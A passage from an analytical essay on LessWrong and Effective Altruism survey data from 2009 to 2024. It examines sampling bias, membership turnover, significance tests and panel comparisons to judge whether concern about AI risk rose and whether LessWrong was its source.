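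Better sampling wouldn't fix every problem with this figure. The question was "How did you first hear about 'Effective Altruism'?", and *A taxonomy of EA origin stories* notes that several people answered about the ideas rather than the term. Someone who had followed Peter Singer's arguments for years and then saw the phrase on LessWrong could reasonably name either one. Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford, who analysed the same topic in the 2017 survey, warned that people were recalling events that may have happened long ago.

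Later surveys suggest that LessWrong's prominence was not due only to where the 2014 team advertised its survey. In 2017, only 19 of 856 respondents (2.2%) came to the survey through LessWrong, according to McGeoch and Hurford. In 2019, Rethink Priorities found that 9.6% of effective altruists had first heard of the movement there, level with 80,000 Hours and behind only personal contacts, at 14%. The movement had gained many new members by then, so the correct figure for 2014 can't be inferred from the 2019 one.

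The LessWrong link is also an imperfect guide to how many rationalists were in the sample. The 2014 questionnaire asked which other movements people identified with, and the raw counts in *A taxonomy of EA origin stories* include 669 for "rationalist/LessWrong", more than for scepticism and atheism (601), environmentalism (390), transhumanism (374) or animal rights (311). Hurford and colleagues left this question out of their report, though it comes closer than anything they published to counting the people in both communities. The 669 may include people who weren't effective altruists, but only 333 respondents said they weren't. Unless many people skipped that question, at least 336 of the 669 were effective altruists, or 41% of the 813. If all 669 were, the share was 82%. Either way, at least 48 effective altruists who identified as rationalists must have reached the survey without using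 the LessWrong link, and giving that link less weight would not reduce their influence on the results.

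## Whether the surveys show change over time

A survey that over-represents LessWrong readers can still measure change if it over-represents them by the same amount every year. The organisers couldn't ensure this. They surveyed a different but overlapping set of volunteers each time, often changed where they advertised, and sometimes changed the questions. A rise in concern about AI between two surveys could therefore mean that people changed their minds, that the community gained and lost members, that the organisers reached a different part of it, or that new wording drew different answers from people with the same opinions.

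### How AI concern can rise though nobody changes their mind

In a hypothetical community of 100 people, 20 think AI is the most important cause and 80 think poverty is. Over two years, 40 of those 80 leave and 40 newcomers replace them. Twelve of the newcomers put AI first.

| | Put AI first, first survey | Put AI first, second survey |
|---|---|---|
| People who stayed | 20 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| People who left | 0 of 40 | – |
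| Newcomers | – | 12 of 40 |
| Everyone surveyed | 20 of 100 | 32 of 100 |

Support for AI could rise from 20% to 32% between two surveys without anyone changing their mind. Asking people in the second survey when they joined wouldn't necessarily reveal this. A third of the longer-standing members might put AI first, compared with a fifth of the community two years earlier, which would make it look as if some of them had switched to AI. To find out that none of them had, the organisers would have to match each person's answers across the two surveys.

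LessWrong's membership turned over fast enough for this to matter. In *2014 Survey Results*, 757 people said they had taken an earlier survey and 598 said they hadn't, so repeaters were 50% of respondents and 56% of those who answered the question. At least a quarter of the people who gave a date for joining the community gave 2013 or later, after the 2012 survey had closed. The ages also suggest turnover. The mean was 27.8 in 2012 and 27.7 in 2014, and the median was 26 both times, whereas a fixed group would have aged two years.

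Repeat respondents also tended to be more active on the site than first-timers. In 2012, about 75% of people who had posted in the site's main section had taken the previous year's survey, while about 75% of lurkers had not. A comparison of repeaters with first-timers is therefore mostly a comparison of committed readers with casual ones.

The close match between the 2009 and 2011 probability estimates is more impressive given the high turnover in respondents. At most 166 of the 1,090 respondents in 2011 could have answered in 2009, so at least 924 of them (about 85%) were new.

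Alexander was reluctant to alter old questions because doing so would spoil comparisons between years. In 2014 he made one of his few changes, renaming the political option "Socialist" to "Social Democratic" without changing its description. He estimated that about eight percentage points' worth of liberals switched to it, apparently because they had disliked the old label. The combined share of liberals and social democrats stayed about the same, but anyone reading only the labels would have concluded that LessWrong had moved sharply to the left.

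### Unfriendly AI between 2012 and 2014

The share of LessWrong respondents who named unfriendly AI as the likeliest catastrophe rose from 13.5% in 2012 to 16.2% in 2014. The usual test of whether a rise like this could be chance divides the difference by its standard error, which is the typical size of the difference that random sampling would produce by itself:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

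Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents, and p is the share in both surveys combined. With 160 votes out of 1,195 and 244 out of 1,503, this gives:

z = (0.1623 − 0.1339) / √(0.1497 × 0.8503 × (1/1,195 + 1/1,503)) ≈ 2.06

Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if z is above 1.96, which corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. The p-value here is about 0.04, so the rise is barely significant. It is no longer significant if you leave out everyone who skipped the question or wrote in their own disaster. AI's share then goes from 14.7% to 17.6%, z is about 1.92, and the p-value is 0.055. The rise is weak evidence of change because its significance depends on how you treat blank answers.

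The choice of starting year matters too. In 2011, 16.5% of respondents chose AI, slightly more than in 2014. The fall from 2011 to 2012 has a z of about 2.1, so it should be taken as seriously as the later rise. A test of all the years from 2011 to 2014 together gives a p-value of about 0.08. The figures look like one low year followed by a recovery.

The test also assumes that the two samples are independent, meaning that nobody's presence or answer in one tells you anything about the other. That is false, because some people answered both times. However, this mistake makes the test too cautious. Someone who picks AI in 2012 will often pick it again in 2014, so part of the luck in the first sample carries over to the second and cancels out when you subtract:

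variance of the difference = V₁ + V₂ − 2 × covariance

V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two shares, and the covariance measures how much the shares vary together. If 400 people answered both surveys and their answers on AI correlated at 0.6 (both numbers are guesses), z would rise from 2.06 to about 2.3.

The more serious problem is that the standard error measures chance variation between random samples, and these surveys did not sample at random. If Alexander's 2014 announcement attracted more of the committed readers, who had named AI more often in 2011, AI's share would rise for a reason that the standard error does not measure.

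People who had read at least three quarters of the Sequences made up 43% of respondents in 2012 and 45% in 2014. Even if they were 20 percentage points more likely than others to name AI, that increase would add only 0.4 points to AI's share, which actually rose by 2.8. So a keener sample probably doesn't explain the rise, at least by this measure. It might reflect a small change of opinion, an unmeasured change in who answered, or no real change.

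### The wider population of 2016

The 2016 survey had twice as many respondents as the 2014 one because the organisers sought out people who had left LessWrong. Yudkowsky had mostly stopped posting there after 2013, and many other writers had moved to their own blogs or to Tumblr. Alexander, who was by then writing mainly on Slate Star Codex, compared the people still on the site in 2015 to spirits haunting a place that its founders had abandoned.

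The organisers thought the turnout fitted the idea that the community had migrated and not shrunk. It does, but advertising more widely would probably have brought in more respondents whatever had happened to the community. Part of the increase also comes from how respondents were counted. In 2014, Slate Star Codex readers had their own questionnaire, and *SSC Survey* told anyone who had already taken the LessWrong one and ticked Slate Star Codex that they could skip it. The 649 people who filled it in aren't in the LessWrong total for that year. Including them brings the 2014 total to 2,152, and the increase to 3,083 is then 43% instead of 105%.

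In the organisers' 2016 breakdown by community, Slate Star Codex outnumbered LessWrong. This does not show that people had moved from one to the other, since a Slate Star Codex reader might never have used LessWrong. The organisers also asked what would bring people back to LessWrong, and the written answers filled five files, which is better evidence of a migration.

The fairest comparison with 2014 uses only the 354 people listed under LessWrong. Of those, 38% were effective altruists, compared with 36% of everyone who answered in 2014. The margin of error on the difference is nearly six points, so there is no sign of change. The published totals don't include the same breakdown for unfriendly AI. AI's share of the votes was 17.6% in both years, but it could have risen among LessWrong readers if people from elsewhere were less worried. Anyone could check this in the public dataset, which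 includes both answers.

Later LessWrong surveys are too small to continue the series. Screwtape lists 61 respondents for 2020, 186 for 2022 and 558 for 2023. Even if the organisers had repeated the catastrophe question word for word, 558 answers would give a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, which is larger than the rise from 2012 to 2014.

### The same effective altruists in 2015 and 2017

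Only one published comparison follows the same people from one survey to another. Hurford and Barnett matched 184 people who had taken both the 2015 and the 2017 EA Surveys, using scrambled versions of their email addresses to keep them anonymous. They then counted how many had started or stopped rating each cause as a top or near-top priority, and did the same for top priority alone. They published percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

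| Cause and rating | Moved into it | Moved out of it | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, top or near-top priority | 36 | 7 | +29 |
| AI, top priority | 24 | 13 | +11 |
| Poverty, top or near-top priority | 9 | 17 | −8 |
| Poverty, top priority | 11 | 35 | −24 |

If people had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split as uneven as 36 to 7 would occur about once in 100,000 times, so these people did become more favourable to AI work. The 17-to-9 split for poverty is much weaker evidence, because chance would produce one at least that uneven about one time in six. But the number of people calling poverty the top priority fell by too much for chance to be a good explanation, though most of them still thought it was near the top. Politics lost a net 13 supporters, and long-term causes other than AI gained 14.

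The full samples don't show the 13-point drop in support for poverty as a cause that appeared among people who answered twice. In 2015, 37% of effective altruists rated poverty the top priority, and in 2017 nearly 41% did, though the rise may not be real because blank answers may have been counted differently in the two years. Newcomers are the most likely reason for the difference. In the 2017 survey, people who had learned about effective altruism in 2014 or later were much more likely to favour poverty than those who had learned about it earlier. In this case, people changed their minds but the overall percentages didn't show it, the reverse of the invented example above.

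In 2017, veterans also favoured AI more than newer members did. About half of those who had learned about effective altruism by 2013 rated AI a top or near-top priority. Hurford and Barnett leaned towards concluding that people move towards AI as they learn more. They were more careful about concluding that people move away from poverty, because the 2015 survey had shown the opposite pattern, with newcomers prioritising poverty less than veterans did. Veterans may have changed their minds in the meantime, or the people who joined in 2016 and 2017 may have had different views from those who joined in 2014 and 2015.

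The 184 people were less than 8% of the effective altruists in the 2015 sample. All of them had stayed interested enough to take a second survey and had given the same email address both times, so anyone who left the movement in 2016 because they disliked its growing interest in AI would be missing. The comparison is good evidence that some committed members changed their minds, but poor evidence of how many effective altruists did. It also covers only the very end of the 2009–2016 period.

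### What members said about their own past

In 2019, Rethink Priorities asked effective altruists whether they had most prioritised a different cause when they first became involved. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% said yes. It also asked which cause that had been, and 57% of the usable answers were global poverty. The next most common was climate change, at 11%.

In another question, people had to choose one broad cause, and 41% chose the long-term future, which included AI and other catastrophic risks. By 2019, 55% of these people had switched from another cause since joining, whereas 84% of those who chose poverty had never changed cause.

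Some of these people joined before 2016, so their answers are evidence about the earlier period. About half of those who joined in 2011 or 2014 had changed cause (52% and 50%), but most people who joined in each of the other years had not. The question didn't ask when the change happened, so someone who joined in 2011 and switched to AI in 2018 would give the same answer as someone who switched in 2012.

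The reported figure leaves out people who had left the movement by 2019, which could make a large difference. If as many people had left as had stayed, and none of those who left had changed cause first, then only 21% of everyone who had ever joined would have changed cause, half the reported figure. Rethink Priorities raised the same problem in its 2020 report on engagement. It found that people who had joined earlier were more involved, but couldn't rule out that less involved people who joined at the same time had dropped out. Sleegers and Moss warn in *EA Survey 2022*, a report on how people join, that any difference between people who joined in different years could be caused by people dropping out.

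People also misremember their earlier views. Someone who now thinks AI is the most important problem may believe they always thought so, which would hide a change. Or they may remember their early interest in malaria nets as stronger than it was, because moving from poverty to AI is a familiar story in the movement. Hurford and Barnett's comparison avoids this problem because it uses what people wrote in 2015.

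### The newest results

The latest figures on causes come from *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, which is based on about 1,850 responses.

| Survey | Rated poverty the top priority | Rated AI the top priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 37% | at most 9.4% |
| 2017 | 41% | 16% |
| 2024 | 30% | 35% |

In 2024, people could give the top rating to several causes. The shares for AI, poverty, animal welfare and biosecurity alone add up to 101%, so some of the 35% also gave another cause the top rating, but this overlap can't explain a rise this large. Opposition to AI work had also faded quickly at the start, with the share of effective altruists who thought it should get no resources falling from about 16% in 2015 to 6% in 2017.

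The organisers at Rethink Priorities noted in 2020 that the trend might have arisen without anyone changing their mind, if supporters of nearer-term causes dropped out while people more concerned about the long-term future joined. There is some evidence that a movement's causes affect who joins. *EA Survey*, Elsey and Moss's report on the 2022 survey and a smaller one that followed, found that almost a third of respondents thought they probably wouldn't have got involved if effective altruism had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. If people like this make up a good part of each year's newcomers, a movement that does more AI work will attract more AI supporters, and the trend will partly sustain itself.

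In these recent surveys, the year people joined explains little about how they prioritize causes. In 2022, newer members generally rated causes slightly higher, except for animal welfare. In 2024, Pedersen and Moss found no substantial relationship between year of joining and the share of resources people would give to long-term causes, after accounting for engagement and several other characteristics. Engagement mattered much more. Highly engaged people would give these causes 39% of the movement's resources, and less engaged people 30%.

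Time in the movement could still have an effect. If people become more engaged over the years, and engagement makes them more concerned about AI, then comparing only people with the same level of engagement removes that effect. But the results don't support the idea that early members, who joined when LessWrong was the largest source of recruits, still differ in their views from later members.

### Did LessWrong bring AI risk into effective altruism?

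People often say that effective altruism got its concern about AI risk from LessWrong. If so, supporters of work on AI risk in the earliest EA Surveys should have come disproportionately from LessWrong, and support among everyone else should have started low and risen later. If LessWrong mainly contributed recruits who already cared about AI risk, support should have fallen as fewer of them joined.

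The earliest data are the least helpful. Hurford and colleagues didn't break down support for AI work in 2014 by how people first heard of effective altruism. The totals do show that at least 77 of the 332 people who supported AI work first heard of effective altruism somewhere other than LessWrong, since only 255 people first heard of it there. Some of them may have read LessWrong afterwards, though. In 2015, people who reached the survey through different links didn't differ significantly in their main cause, but so few people put AI first that year that a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

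Later surveys do link LessWrong with concern about AI. In 2019, Rethink Priorities found that the odds of rating AI the top priority were 2.5 times as high for LessWrong members as for other effective altruists with similar characteristics (95% interval: 1.8 to 3.4). For example, if 15% of non-members gave AI the top rating, about 31% of comparable members would. Members were also about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future when they could pick only one broad cause.

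This pattern fits the claim, but it is weak support for a claim about history. Some people may have joined LessWrong because they were already worried about AI, which the site discusses constantly. The statistical models also explained only 2–11% of the variation in how people rated causes. LessWrong wasn't the only influence linked with rating AI highly, since the odds of doing so were 1.9 times as high for people who had got involved through 80,000 Hours.

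The 2017 survey found a similar pattern by location. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where MIRI and CFAR are based, 63% of effective altruists rated AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 45% elsewhere. But the Bay Area is also the centre of the AI industry, and people who want to work on AI move there.

The surveys fit poorly with the idea of a steady supply of recruits from LessWrong. LessWrong introduced 31% of the effective altruists in the 2014 sample to the movement, 20% in 2015 and 9.6% in 2019, and its share was still in single digits in 2024. Support for AI kept rising from 2015 onward. The 2015 and 2019 samples were about the same size, but the number of people who had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong fell from about 470 to 240 or fewer, so the movement's growth doesn't fully explain the fall in LessWrong's share. Even if all of these recruits had chosen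 the long-term future in 2019, they would have made up less than a third of the people who did.

Changes in advertising don't make this version of the claim defensible. In 2014, 35% of the effective altruists in the sample had used the LessWrong link, while in 2017 only about 2% of respondents came from the site. If LessWrong readers were especially concerned about AI, that drop should have lowered support for AI as a cause, but support rose. Advertising through other channels may have raised it. In 2024, 18.5% of respondents came through 80,000 Hours, which by then was closely associated with work on AI.

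A more limited version of the claim still holds. LessWrong was the largest single source of early members, its readers tended to think AI research was important, and most of the later support came from people who had started with other causes. One would expect this pattern if early members from LessWrong gradually persuaded the rest, but also if somebody else persuaded people. Bostrom and Sandberg were surveying experts on the risk from superintelligent AI in Oxford, where the Centre for Effective Altruism later had its headquarters, in July 2008, before LessWrong existed.

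The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations because they recorded how people came to effective altruism, not who persuaded them about AI. Someone who joined through Giving What We Can in 2012, argued with a LessWrong reader at a meetup and gave to MIRI three years later would count as a recruit of Giving What We Can. So would someone who joined the same way but was convinced by a Bostrom lecture.
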